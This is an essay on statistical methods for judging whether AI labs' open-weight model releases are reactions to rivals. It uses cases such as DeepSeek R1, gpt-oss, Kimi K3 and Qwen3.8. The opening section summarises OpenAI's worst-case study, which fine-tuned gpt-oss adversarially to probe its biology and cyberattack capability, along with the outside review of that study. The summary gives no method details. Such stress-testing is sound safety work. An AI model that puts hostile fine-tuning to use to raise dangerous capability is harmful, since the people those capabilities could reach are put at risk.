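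In biology, the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed o3 model on one of the team's four main tests and lower on the other three. It was generally the most capable of the open models, though often by a small margin. In cybersecurity, every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, and none of the models could complete a simulated attack on a network without hints. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that, even after this training, gpt-oss did not reach the company's threshold for "High" capability in either field.

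The study used small training sets and basic tools, so a determined attacker might do better. Wallace and colleagues also did not give the rival open models the same hostile training, so they underestimated what attackers could already do with those models and may have overstated how much gpt-oss added.

Outsiders reviewed the methods but did not repeat the experiments. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), few organisations other than the major laboratories had the infrastructure to do so. The reviewers were the biological-risk non-profit SecureBio, the AI evaluation organisation METR and the researcher Daniel Kang. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI says it acted on 11.

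According to METR (2025), which made 17 of the 22 recommendations, OpenAI first sent the reviewers a draft of the study with preliminary results for a different model, o4-mini. The reviewers met OpenAI's researchers and made their recommendations, and OpenAI then ran the experiments on gpt-oss with those in mind. It considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, a little under three weeks.

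OpenAI could start the review before it had tested gpt-oss, and perhaps before gpt-oss was ready to test, which is useful for estimating lead time. The 14 days were a limit on what reviewers could ask for, so they don't show how long the review or the changes took. OpenAI calls the review a "multi-week process" and gives no dates. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account, so outsiders are unlikely to learn much more.

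Some of the missing dates can be worked out from rivals' releases. SecureBio and OpenAI had finished one set of biology tests before Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking came out in July 2025. OpenAI had mainly used R1-0528, an update of R1, in its own comparison and added the two newer models partway through, so some of the testing must have taken place in the five weeks before gpt-oss came out on 5 August. This fits with OpenAI's July announcement that it was delaying the model for more safety tests, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

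These comparisons also suggest that one open release can encourage another even if the second developer has no wish to compete. OpenAI wanted to know how much risk gpt-oss would add to what people could already download. With K2 and Qwen3 Thinking included, it concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, and Wallace and colleagues say their findings contributed to the decision to release. Chinese developers had thus made gpt-oss easier to justify. Without K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, OpenAI might have decided differently or released later, but R1-0528 alone could have been enough to support the same conclusion.

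### Alibaba's preview, three days after Kimi K3

On 19 July 2026, three days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Alibaba previewed its Qwen3.8 model. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) describes the preview as coming "hot on Moonshot AI's heels". Alibaba also promised to publish the weights.

Alibaba could not have trained the model in those three days. *Qwen 3.8* (dsebastien, 2026) lists 2.4 trillion parameters, with 95 billion active per token, compared with 37 billion for V3. Training compute grows roughly in proportion to active parameters, so training on as much text as V3, with the same efficiency, would take about 7.2 million GPU-hours. To finish in three days, Alibaba would have needed about 99,000 chips like DeepSeek's, with no time left for post-training or tests.

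A suitable base model would have reduced the work, but Alibaba may not have had one. According to The Decoder, one of its developers called Qwen3.8 the team's first multimodal model with more than a trillion parameters. Qwen3.8 shares an architecture with Qwen3.5, which would have saved design work but not pretraining. Advance word of K3 would change the conclusion only if it had reached Alibaba weeks or months earlier, and then Alibaba would have been reacting to the news rather than the release.

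The other decisions needed far less time.

| Alibaba's decision | Time after K3's announcement | Shortest plausible lead time | Could it be a reaction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build Qwen3.8 | 3 days | Weeks to months | No |
| Offer a preview on 19 July | 3 days | A day or two, if the model was running | Yes |
| Promise the weights | 3 days | A day or less | Yes |
| Make final changes before the full launch | 17 days | Days to two weeks | Yes |

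The preview shows some signs of haste. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that it arrived without a model card or any benchmark results, whereas Alibaba had published a full set for its previous flagship, Qwen3.7-Max, in May. Alibaba also offered access at a tenth of the normal price. According to The Decoder, the company was probably trying, in part, to disrupt K3's momentum while K3 was still available only through Moonshot's own app and API. But *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that Alibaba gave the preview at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and it would have known the date of the conference long before K3 appeared. Alibaba may have shown an unfinished model simply because the conference gave it an opportunity.

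Alibaba's promise to release the weights is the more interesting decision because it broke with the company's usual practice. Since January 2025, Alibaba had kept the largest models in its Max line closed and published only smaller ones. It made the promise three days after Moonshot's, without giving a release date or a licence. A company can make such a promise in an afternoon, so three days was ample time to react. However, no public evidence shows when Alibaba decided, and it could have done so months earlier and saved the news for the conference.

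K3 might also have influenced the finished model. Alibaba described the preview as "continuously evolving" and released the full version through its API on 2 August, two weeks later. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning runs for R1-Zero and R1 would have fitted into those two weeks, so Alibaba had time for some further training aimed at K3's strengths. According to Fortune (2026), Alibaba then said that Qwen3.8-Max narrowly beat K3 on key benchmarks. Alibaba published no scores with the preview, so outsiders can't tell how much of that lead the preview already had.

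## Working out how often releases coincide by chance

On 25 March 2026, three academics filed a plan to run an experiment on whichever eligible language model came out next. Six days later xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4.20, which was clearly not a response to the academics. New models come out so often that a six-day wait is ordinary, and so are many short gaps between rivals' releases. The base rate is the chance that two releases would fall within a given window if neither developer reacted to the other.

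### The formula

Suppose releases arrive at random at an average rate of λ a day, and the chance of one today does not depend on how long ago the last one was. The chance of a day without a release is then e^(−λ), and the chance of k such days in a row is e^(−λk). The chance of at least one release within k days is therefore

1 − exp(−λk).

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) provides a worked example. It proposes that researchers preregister their whole analysis (file it in advance) and then run it on the first eligible model released afterwards, to stop them from adjusting their prompts until a model gives the answer they want. To show how long that takes, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah dated 20 models released between 7 August 2025 and 27 May 2026. A researcher who started on a random day would have waited 14.5 days on average,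 with a median of 10.3.

A mean wait of 14.5 days gives λ = 1/14.5, or about 0.069 releases a day. The formula's predictions fit the 20 dates closely.

| Window | Chance of a release, from the formula | Share of the period with a release that soon |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 19% | 18% |
| 7 days | 38% | 38% |
| 14 days | 62% | 60% |
| 30 days | 87% | 84% |

The median wait also fits random arrival. If releases arrive at random with a mean wait of 14.5 days, the median should be 14.5 × ln 2, or 10.1 days, which is close to the actual 10.3. With evenly spaced releases, the mean wait would have been only 7.7 days, half the average gap of 15.4 days between the 20 models. The formula is therefore a reasonable description of these models. This doesn't prove that the developers ignored each other, because reactions that hurry some releases and delay others could leave a pattern that looks random.

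The base rate also limits how much a short gap can count as evidence. Even if a developer responding to a rival were certain to publish within a week, a gap of a week or less would be only 1/0.38, or 2.6, times as probable for a response as for an unrelated release. This likelihood ratio would raise an initial 20 per cent belief in a response to about 40 per cent. For a 30-day window the ratio is at most 1.1, which would barely change the initial belief.

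### Which releases to count

These figures are a poor guide to open-weight releases because Thomas and colleagues included only OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and did not require open weights. Their set includes hosted models such as GPT-5.5 but nothing from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Meta.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) has a more suitable list, compiled to study how bond yields move around AI releases. The list covers 47 releases from eight developers between November 2022 and August 2025, 23 of them open-weight. The open-weight releases run from Meta's first LLaMA model on 24 February 2023 to gpt-oss on 5 August 2025. There are 22 gaps between them over 893 days, an average of one release every 40.6 days.

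| Releases counted | Number | Average gap | Chance of one within 7 days | Within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, open and closed | 47 | 21.3 days | 28% | 76% |
| Open-weight | 23 | 40.6 days | 16% | 52% |
| Open-weight, Chinese developers | 9 | 79.3 days | 8% | 32% |
| Open-weight, Meta only | 7 | 128.5 days | 5% | 21% |

The chance of a release within a week varies more than fivefold, depending on which releases count as comparable. The right row depends on the claim. If observers would have called any developer's open model a response, the calculation should include all 23 releases, even if Meta happened to publish the one in question. The last row is appropriate only if somebody had a reason to watch Meta in particular before seeing the dates.

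Such a row isn't possible for OpenAI, because it published no open language model between GPT-2 and gpt-oss, and a single release doesn't establish a rate. At the rate for all open-weight releases, the chance of at least one within 197 days of R1 is 99 per cent. An open release by just any developer in that time is therefore no evidence of a reaction, and any evidence has to come from the fact that the developer was OpenAI.

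The list involves judgements. Meta gave the first LLaMA's weights only to approved researchers, but the weights leaked a week later. Leaving that model out shortens the average gap to 35.7 days and raises the 30-day chance from 52 to 57 per cent. Björkegren also omits Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and Tencent, considering their releases for English-speaking audiences less important. If those four had added ten releases over the same period, the 30-day chance would be 66 per cent. The list stops in August 2025, so anyone judging a pair of releases from 2026 needs newer dates.

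### Windows and pairs chosen after the fact

An analyst can fairly ask how often a gap as short as the observed one would occur by chance, provided they chose the pair of releases and the way of measuring the gap before seeing the dates. Otherwise, they can pick whichever measure makes the gap look rarest. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 one day after Thinking Machines released Inkling, and published the weights 12 days after Inkling's release. At the 2023–25 open-weight rate, the chance of a release within one day is 2 per cent, and within 12 days it is 26 per cent. An analyst who tries both measures and reports only the first makes the coincidence look about ten times rarer than if they had reported the second.

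The lead times from the previous check can be used to set the window in advance. A few days or weeks is sensible if the claim is that a rival's release changed only the release date. A claim that it led a developer to train a new model needs a window of months, and releases usually coincide by chance so often in a window that long that the gap between them is uninformative.

Choosing the pair after seeing the release dates is a bigger problem. People notice and remember the closest pairs, such as R1 and Moonshot's Kimi k1.5, which came out on the same day. With 22 gaps at the open-weight rate, the chance that at least one is a day or less is 42 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for a gap picked in advance. There are also many rival releases to choose from. Zhang and colleagues found that the leading models of four developers each faced between 48 and 74 comparable rival releases over their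 lives.

A cluster of releases like the one in November 2025 is more likely to happen by chance than it looks. OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic all released models on the list from Thomas and colleagues between 13 and 24 November. The chance of three more releases within 11 days of one particular release is about 4 per cent, but any of 17 releases on the list could have started such a run. If the 17 chances were independent, the probability of at least one run would be 46 per cent. They overlap, so the true figure is somewhat lower, but still far above 4 per cent.

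The preregistration study's remedy would work here too. Before the next major release, an analyst could write down which developers count as rivals, which milestone to use and how soon a release must follow to count as a response. The rivals' next few releases would then be a fair test, because the analyst would have set these criteria before knowing the dates.

### Calendar bunching

The formula assumes that a release is equally likely on any day, but developers favour some days over others. All 20 models that Thomas and colleagues dated came out between Monday and Friday. This pattern alone makes another release on any given weekday 40 per cent more likely than the average rate implies. Outside that sample, though, Meta released Llama 4 on a Saturday. The longest gap among the 20 models was the 49 days from 17 December 2025 to 4 February 2026, which included the winter break. When developers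 avoid the holidays, their releases are closer together during the rest of the year.

The marketplace data suggest stronger bunching. Zhang and colleagues found that models in the top quarter for capability arrived at a rate of 0.54 a week. Random arrivals at that rate would put at least one model in 42 per cent of weeks, but only 24 per cent of weeks had any, and those weeks averaged more than two. Rivals may not have been reacting to each other, because developers often publish several versions at once, as OpenAI did with the two sizes of gpt-oss. An analyst should therefore count each family of models as a single release before looking for reactions.

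*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski, 2026) makes the boldest claim about how the calendar affects releases, arguing that after R1 came out nine days before the 2025 Lunar New Year, Chinese developers learned to publish around the holiday, when people spend most time online. Its 2026 examples are Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, ByteDance's Doubao 2.0 and Zhipu AI's GLM-5, followed by Western models including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The paper calls the pattern periodic and describes the holiday as a Schelling point, a date companies choose without talking to each other because each expects the others to choose it.

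They do not test this statistically, but the two lists allow a rough test. Björkegren lists nine open releases by Chinese developers between August 2023 and April 2025. Two of them, Qwen 1.5 and R1, came out within two weeks of a Lunar New Year. If releases were spread evenly, the expected number would be 0.8, and two or more would fall that close by chance about 20 per cent of the time. R1 inspired the theory, so it can't help confirm it. Without R1, one of the remaining eight releases fell near the holiday, against an expected 0.7. If the window is instead the six weeks before the holiday, DeepSeek-V3 also counts, which makes two of eight against an expected 1.1.

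A habit that supposedly formed after R1 wouldn't show up in those years. For 2026, the list from Thomas and colleagues has four models released within two weeks of Lunar New Year on 17 February, when we would expect two. But it has five in the equally long 29-day period from 13 November 2025, with no Lunar New Year nearby. The February models also came straight after the long winter gap, so Western developers may just have been returning to work.

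The idea is more plausible for Chinese developers, who have an obvious commercial reason to publish before a holiday. But one wave of releases and the release that inspired it are too little evidence to establish a recurring pattern. A much better test would be to predict in writing which developers will publish, and when, before the next Lunar New Year on 6 February 2027.

If the wave is real, reactions are harder to detect. If Chinese developers published open models at three times their usual rate in those weeks, the chance that one release follows another within seven days would rise from 8 to 23 per cent, even if no developer was reacting to another. The baseline for two releases in the same February should therefore come from other Februaries, once there are enough of them.

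### Shuffling the dates

A permutation test, or shuffled-date test, estimates how often releases coincide by chance without using a formula. The analyst picks a measure of closeness, such as the number of releases that follow a rival's within a week, and calculates it for the real calendar. A computer then makes thousands of fake calendars by moving the dates around at random. If only 2 per cent of the fake calendars have at least as many close pairs as the real one, chance is a poor explanation for the real number.

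Björkegren uses two versions of this method to check the bond results, each with 5,000 shuffles. One draws fake release dates from all business days. The other keeps the real dates and shuffles which releases belong to which group, for example open or closed. For judging responses, the second version has the advantage of preserving any busy seasons. The first would scatter releases across the winter break, which would make the real calendar look clustered for reasons unrelated to rivalry.

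Applied to the 47 releases, the second version counts how often an open release comes directly after another open release on the list. If open releases provoke each other, this should happen often. It happens nine times, while shuffling the labels gives an average of 10.8, and 91 per cent of all possible shuffles have at least nine. By this measure, there is no sign that open releases provoke each other, and one of the nine pairs does not involve rivals, since DeepSeek released both V3 and R1.

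The absence of a pattern is weak evidence, because there are too few releases to reliably reveal a modest one. By chance alone, about 3.5 of the 22 open-weight gaps should be a week or shorter, and it would take seven or more to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent threshold. If one open release in ten provoked another within a week, on top of those that would have come out anyway, the count would reach seven only 27 per cent of the time. Even if one in five did, the test would miss the effect about 40 per cent of the time.

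### Self-exciting models

A Hawkes model, also called a self-exciting model, describes events that make further events more likely, as an earthquake does with its aftershocks. Applied to releases, it lets the rate jump after each one and then decay:

λ(t) = μ + Σ α e^(−β(t − tᵢ)).

Here μ is the background rate, the sum runs over every earlier release date tᵢ, α is the size of the jump and β is how quickly it fades. The ratio α/β is the average number of extra releases that each release directly triggers. A ratio of zero gives the constant rate used in the base-rate formula, and a ratio of 0.2 means one extra release for every five.

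To estimate who reacts to whom, the model needs a separate jump for every ordered pair of developers, because DeepSeek's effect on OpenAI may differ from OpenAI's effect on DeepSeek. The eight developers on Björkegren's list make 56 such pairs, but there are only 47 releases from which to estimate the jumps. An analyst can use a single jump for all pairs instead, but the result won't show whether one particular developer reacts to another. Releases with a shared cause also tend to look in the model as if one triggered another. If a policy change or a fall in costs leads three companies to publish in the same month, the second and third releases look like responses to the first.

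More frequent releases don't necessarily help, because they leave few quiet periods for comparison. Zhang and colleagues had this problem when they measured how rivals' releases affect sales. A model's share of marketplace revenue fell by about 23 per cent in the four weeks after a comparable rival appeared, and by about 21 per cent in the few four-week periods with no comparable release nearby. They had to find another way to measure the rivals' effect.

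The data contain one hint of clustering. Anthropic's eight frontier releases came a median of one week after the most recent rival release. Other developers released 22 frontier models over the same 116 weeks, and if those had arrived at random, the median would have been about three and a half weeks. Chance would give a median as short as Anthropic's between 3 and 11 per cent of the time, depending on how the weeks are rounded. But eight releases is a very small sample, and busy seasons would produce the same pattern.

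### Rivals that keep apart

All of these tests look for releases that are unusually close together, but a company may well react to a rival by releasing at a different time. Economists have studied this most thoroughly in the film industry. Einav (2002) explains in *Seasonality and Competition in Time* that the release date is one of a studio's main strategic decisions because studios do not compete on ticket prices and films have short lives. Demand also peaks at certain times of year, so studios want to release on busy weekends but prefer to avoid competing films.

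Belleflamme (2015) compares the result to a game of chicken, in which every studio hopes another will give way, and some announce their dates far in advance to make that happen. In 2014, two superhero films were due to open on 6 May 2016. The studio behind *Batman v Superman* said at first that it was not considering a change, but later moved the film to 25 March. The final dates were six weeks apart, so anyone who had only those dates would think the releases were unrelated, although one studio had moved because of the other.

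Films can still bunch together because of the calendar, even when studios are trying to avoid each other. Einav (2010), in *Not All Rivals Look Alike*, estimated a model of this game and found that films cluster too much around big holiday weekends, and that box office revenue would rise if distributors moved some of them by a week or two. ZEW's *Strategic Change of a Movie's Release Date Drives up Sales* likewise reports that a well-judged move increases sales. The spacing of releases alone therefore can't separate the calendar's influence from the studios' efforts to avoid each other.

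AI developers have some of the same incentives. A leading model's share of marketplace revenue typically halves within a few months, and a launch in the same week as a stronger rival's may get little attention. Zhang and colleagues simulate an extreme version of this release race, in which each of two developers releases four models a year when a release costs 0.6 per cent of annual market revenue. If the developers ignored each other, a third of one's releases would fall in the same month as one of the other's. In the simulation none do, because each developer considers the age of the other's model before deciding whether to release. A test for clustering would show fewer coincidences than expected by chance, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the developers were not reacting to each other, although they do so every month.

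Real developers don't behave quite like that, as Anthropic's one-week median shows. But the open-weight releases on Björkegren's list are a little more spread out than would be expected by chance. The shortest of the 22 gaps is seven days, between Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.2 in September 2024. If releases arrived at random at the same rate, the shortest gap would average about two days, and all 22 gaps would be at least a week only 2 or 3 per cent of the time.

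The length of the shortest gap may suggest that open-weight developers avoid each other, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because, like a striking pair, it stands out only after you have looked at the dates. A more ordinary measure is the number of gaps of a week or less. Chance alone would produce 3.5 such gaps on average, and a count as low as the observed one comes up about one time in ten. Missing models could also explain the spacing. The list leaves out Moonshot's Kimi K2 and the Qwen3 updates that Alibaba published less than two weeks later, in July 2025, and adding other developers' releases can only shorten the shortest gap or leave it unchanged.

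## Ruling out policy changes, falling costs and other common causes

On 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek published R1, Donald Trump became president and revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI. The change of government is therefore another possible explanation for the American open models that followed.

A diagram with arrows from causes to effects helps lay out the possibilities. If a policy encouraged two developers to publish, an arrow runs from the policy to each release, and the releases will tend to come close together even if neither prompted the other. Statisticians call such a policy a confounder, and the usual remedy is to compare developers that it affected equally.

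But a rival's release can also prompt the policy, which then prompts the later release. In that case, comparing developers under the same policy would hide part of the rival's influence. This sequence is plausible here. *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Daniels and Dohmen, 2026) recommends that the United States support open models, adjust its export controls and reward permissive licensing to counter the influence China hopes to gain from its own technology. If officials thought the same way in 2025, their support for open models was partly an effect of Chinese releases. An analyst therefore needs to know why a government adopted a policy before adjusting for it.

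### Policy changes in 2025

| Date | Change | Developers affected | Decision it could influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 January | US publishes export rule covering model weights | Those with very large closed models | Openness |
| 20 January | Trump revokes Biden's AI order | Mainly American | Openness, indirectly |
| 13 May | US says it will not enforce the export rule | Those with very large closed models | Openness |
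| 23 July | US AI Action Plan supports open models | Mainly American | Openness and date |
| 2 August | EU duties on general-purpose models begin | Any that supply the EU | Openness and date |

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the export rule. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the new control on weights covered only certain advanced closed models. *The Parting Blow*, a guide by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, explains that a developer would need a licence to export the weights of a model trained with at least 10^26 operations, unless it had published them. The rule also exempted closed models trained with less computing than the most advanced published model, so an open release trained with enough computing would have raised the threshold for everyone.

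The rule therefore gave the developer of a very large closed model a reason to open it, but R1 and gpt-oss were too small to have needed a licence even if they had been closed. DeepSeek trained R1's base model, V3, with about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, by the usual approximation of six operations per active parameter per token. That is a thirtieth of the 10^26 threshold. OpenAI's 2.1 million chip-hours for gpt-oss-120b also come to far less than the threshold, even if every chip ran at its top speed.

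Developers had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. On 13 May, BIS announced in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it was withdrawing the rule and would not enforce it. A year later, GAO, Congress's audit office, found in its decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still in the federal regulations. BIS had sent a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The date to use when judging developers' motives is 13 May 2025, because from then on they had no reason to expect enforcement.

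Biden's order had set safety standards and reporting requirements for developers of advanced models, as Özcan and colleagues describe, but it did not ban open weights. In a report prepared under the order, NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, listed Meta, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the developers that had released them. Revoking the order may have made future restrictions seem less likely, but it can't have caused R1's openness, since DeepSeek had promised to open the model two months earlier. The two events share a date partly because of time zones. When Trump took office at noon in Washington, it was already 1 a.m. on 21 January in Beijing.

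The Action Plan lets developers choose between open and closed releases but says the government should create "a supportive environment for open models" (text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) called this support unexpected, which would make 23 July a good date from which to look for its effects. However, Özcan and colleagues mention an earlier public statement by a White House adviser that suggested similar support, so some developers may have expected it. The plan cannot explain why OpenAI began work on an open model, because the press had reported that work by April.

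The EU AI Act's duties apply to both American and Chinese developers that supply the European market, so they could be a common cause of releases in both countries. The Act excuses open models from some documentation requirements unless they pose systemic risks, which is a mild incentive to publish weights. It also gave models put on the market before 2 August 2025 until August 2027 to comply. A developer hoping to postpone its duties would have released a model shortly before the 2025 date, so a release shortly afterwards is poor evidence that the deadline had any influence.

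### Falling costs and the lag behind closed models

Several developers can reach the same capability at about the same time simply because it has become affordable. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the price of using a model of fixed quality fell by 71 per cent a year between February 2024 and October 2026. At that rate, the price would have fallen by almost half in the 197 days between the releases of R1 and gpt-oss.

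Training costs are harder to track because few developers publish them. Taboga compares DeepSeek's figure of 5.6 million dollars for training V3 with outside estimates of 79 million for GPT-4 and 170 million for the largest Llama 3.1 model. These figures don't show how fast costs fell, because they cover different companies and DeepSeek's figure excludes the cost of its earlier research. Other analysts have questioned DeepSeek's efficiency claims.

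Suppose, for illustration, that the cost of training a model to a given level also falls by 71 per cent a year. If two developers each start as soon as they can afford it, the one with the smaller budget has to wait

ln(larger budget ÷ smaller budget) ÷ 1.24 years

after the other. With 10 per cent less to spend, it starts 31 days later, and with half as much, about 204 days later. If their projects take equally long, their releases will be the same distance apart. Two developers with similar budgets could thus publish a month apart without either paying any attention to the other.

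A short lag between closed and open models can also make an open release look like a response, because open developers who are close behind will often publish soon after a closed competitor even if they are following their own schedule. In 2024, the research group Epoch AI estimated the lag at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. By July 2026, Kimi K3 ranked third on an index of overall capability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Taboga finds no visible tendency for the best closed models to widen their lead.

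Falling costs can help explain why a developer built a model, but not why it published the weights, because falling costs make closed models cheaper too. Costs also depend partly on rivals' releases. Zhang and colleagues found that the prices of models already on sale hardly fell, and that when they weighted models by use, those prices rose by about 11 per cent a year. Nearly all of the decline in the quality-adjusted price came from new models that offered more for the money. R1 was one of them, with an API price less than a twentieth of that of OpenAI's o1-preview. An analyst who adjusts for falling prices before looking for R1's influence will therefore remove some of that influence.

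### Customers who want the weights

Some customers have to run a model themselves. The Action Plan points to businesses and governments that cannot send their sensitive data to a closed model's vendor. Taboga adds companies that want to fine-tune a model on their own data, but considers the whole group small, because its members need chips, specialist staff and their own tests. Demand for open models was already substantial before R1. Meta was reporting almost 350 million downloads of its Llama models by 2024, according to Björkegren.

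Taboga estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 64 per cent of traffic on the OpenRouter marketplace in the week of R1's release and 62 per cent a year later, but only 23 per cent by July 2026. Most of this apparent shift in demand came too late to explain anything released in 2025. The figures cover only hosted use, so they exclude, for example, a bank that runs an open model on its own computers.

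Demand that grows over several years may persuade a developer to start publishing weights, but it's a much weaker explanation for a release in a particular week, unless a large customer or contract set a deadline.

### Comparing developers

An analyst can separate a shared cause from a rival's influence by looking for developers that faced one without the other. For example, Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* reports that the Chinese company Baidu had pursued a closed strategy but has begun to publish the weights of some of its flagship models. Baidu competes directly with DeepSeek and had no obvious reason to change because of the US government's support for American open models. Competition is therefore a better explanation than American policy. Falling costs could still have contributed, as could the Chinese government, which Taboga says subsidises computing for eligible companies.

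Anthropic is a less informative comparison. Like OpenAI, it faced R1, the Action Plan and the same fall in costs, yet it kept its models closed. So none of these influences was enough to make every American developer open its weights. But comparing two companies that faced the same influences can't show which one mattered to OpenAI.

If a rival's release is the cause, the developers that compete most closely with that rival should change course the most. The analyst should rank developers by how closely they compete with the rival before looking at what they did, because it is easy to decide afterwards that any developer that changed course must have felt threatened.

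The change should also begin after its supposed cause. Björkegren notes that since 2023, the number of open models and the number of developers publishing them had been growing faster than those for closed models. That trend began before R1 and all the policies in the table. More open releases would therefore be expected after January 2025 even without a new influence, so only an increase beyond the existing trend would be evidence of one.

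Difference-in-differences combines these comparisons. It takes the change among the developers most exposed to a rival and subtracts the change among other developers over the same period. In the invented example below, a rival publishes an open model halfway through the year.

| Group | Open releases in the six months before | In the six months after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close competitors | 4 of 20 (20%) | 9 of 20 (45%) | +25 points |
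| Other developers | 6 of 20 (30%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | +10 points |

The estimated effect is 25 − 10 = 15 percentage points. The ten-point rise among the other developers represents the effect of everything that affected both groups, such as falling costs.

This comparison works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rival's release. Earlier data can help check this. If close competitors had already gained 10 points more than the others over the previous six months, only 5 of the 15 points could be attributed to the rival's release. The estimate will be too low if the other developers also reacted to the rival, which is quite likely because everyone in the industry hears about a major release within hours.

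Small samples are a worse problem. With 20 releases in each cell of the table, the margin of error is about 41 points, so we can learn almost nothing from an estimate of 15 points. The analyst would need roughly 150 releases in each cell, or 600 altogether, to distinguish a 15-point effect from chance. Björkegren's whole list has only 47. For now, difference-in-differences is mainly useful for thinking through a comparison, and published estimates of this kind deserve suspicion if they are based on a few dozen models.

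Zhang and colleagues show how easily such a comparison can mislead. They wanted to know how prices affect sales, and DeepSeek's models had arrived at about a tenth of competitors' prices. For the eight weeks from 20 January 2025, they tested whether each model's price could be predicted from how much more than V3 it had cost beforehand. The relationship was strong, but it was strong in all 26 eight-week windows in their data, and DeepSeek's window was typical. The test had mostly picked up the tendency of expensive models to stay expensive. Anyone who finds that developers behaved differently after R1 should repeat their test on dates when nothing much happened.

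### The reflection problem

If a group of developers becomes more open together, the group's behaviour may not show whether its members influenced each other. The economist Charles Manski named this the reflection problem in 1993. A person and their reflection move together, and someone who knew nothing about mirrors could not tell from the movements alone which one caused the other to move.

A little algebra shows why more data of the same kind doesn't help. Suppose each developer's openness, y, depends on the group's average openness, m, and on a shared cause, z, such as falling costs:

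y = bm + cz.

Here b measures how strongly developers react to each other and c how strongly they react to costs. Averaging over the group gives m = bm + cz, and therefore

m = cz ÷ (1 − b).

If a one-unit fall in costs raises average openness by ten points, developers may be ignoring each other completely (c = 10, b = 0), or half of the increase may equally come from mutual influence (c = 5, b = 0.5).

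The way to rule out common causes is to find something that affected only one developer. For example, the vLLM developers asked Moonshot to delay K3's weights for reasons unrelated to costs or policy. If a competitor had then moved its own release to fit Moonshot's new date, a shared cause would be a poor explanation. Delays from a failed training run or a chip shortage at one company would be equally useful evidence, but developers seldom disclose them.

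### Learning from a rival or competing with it

Technical spillover is hard to separate from competition because a company that wants to beat R1 will also read DeepSeek's report on how R1 works. Its next model will come out after R1 and resemble it, whether the company was worried about losing customers or had learned a better way to train.

Developers can also train on closed models' answers. In February 2026, according to Taboga, Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed about 3.4 million of these to Moonshot and said they focused on coding, tool use and multi-step reasoning, the areas where K3 later did best. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied that such data went into K3.

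Taboga gives a reason to doubt that copying answers could account for a model like K3. If an imitator has a small chance ε of departing from the original's behaviour at each step, its chance of departing at least once in T steps is

1 − (1 − ε)^T.

If an imitator has a 1 per cent chance of making a mistake at each step, its chance of making at least one is about 10 per cent over ten steps and 63 per cent over a hundred. It has not learned how to recover from its own mistakes, so it should do worst on long tasks. K3 came second on a test made up of long office projects, which suggests that Moonshot did much more than copy, even if Anthropic's accusation is true.

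Changes to prices, licences and release dates need no technical knowledge, so they are much better evidence of competition than changes to a model's design. When OpenAI announced free access to o3-mini three days after R1, for example, it was not applying anything from DeepSeek's report. Spillover is easier to see among developers with little reason to compete, such as a university group that adopts a published method.

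K3's staged launch makes it unusually easy to distinguish reactions to the model from use of its published methods. K3 was announced on 16 July 2026, and its weights and technical report were released on 27 July. Unless it had early access, a developer that changed its plans between those dates was reacting to K3's abilities, price or publicity, and could not have been using its published methods. On 19 July, within that period, Alibaba promised to open Qwen3.8. DeepSeek published R1's weights and report on the same day, so the dates of later releases can't be used to make the same distinction.

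### What financial markets can add

Share prices offer a measure of competitive exposure that doesn't depend on what developers did next. Taboga compares price changes around R1 and K3.

| | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 index | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | no price | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | no price | −35.1% |
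| OpenAI (futures) | no price | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | no price | −1.8% |

The market as a whole fell equally in both periods, but different companies bore the losses. Taboga interprets this to mean that investors saw R1 as a sign that AI might need fewer chips, and K3 as another strong competitor at existing prices. These are raw price changes that don't isolate the effect of either model. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and in July 2026 investors were also revaluing chip makers while the conflict between the United States and Iran escalated again. The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic come from futures on cryptocurrency exchanges, where thin trading can make prices unreliable.

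Share prices fell mainly between 24 and 27 January, several days after R1 came out, once outside analyses and early usage figures had circulated. OpenAI had announced free access to o3-mini on 23 January, so the fall can't have prompted that decision, though R1 itself could have.

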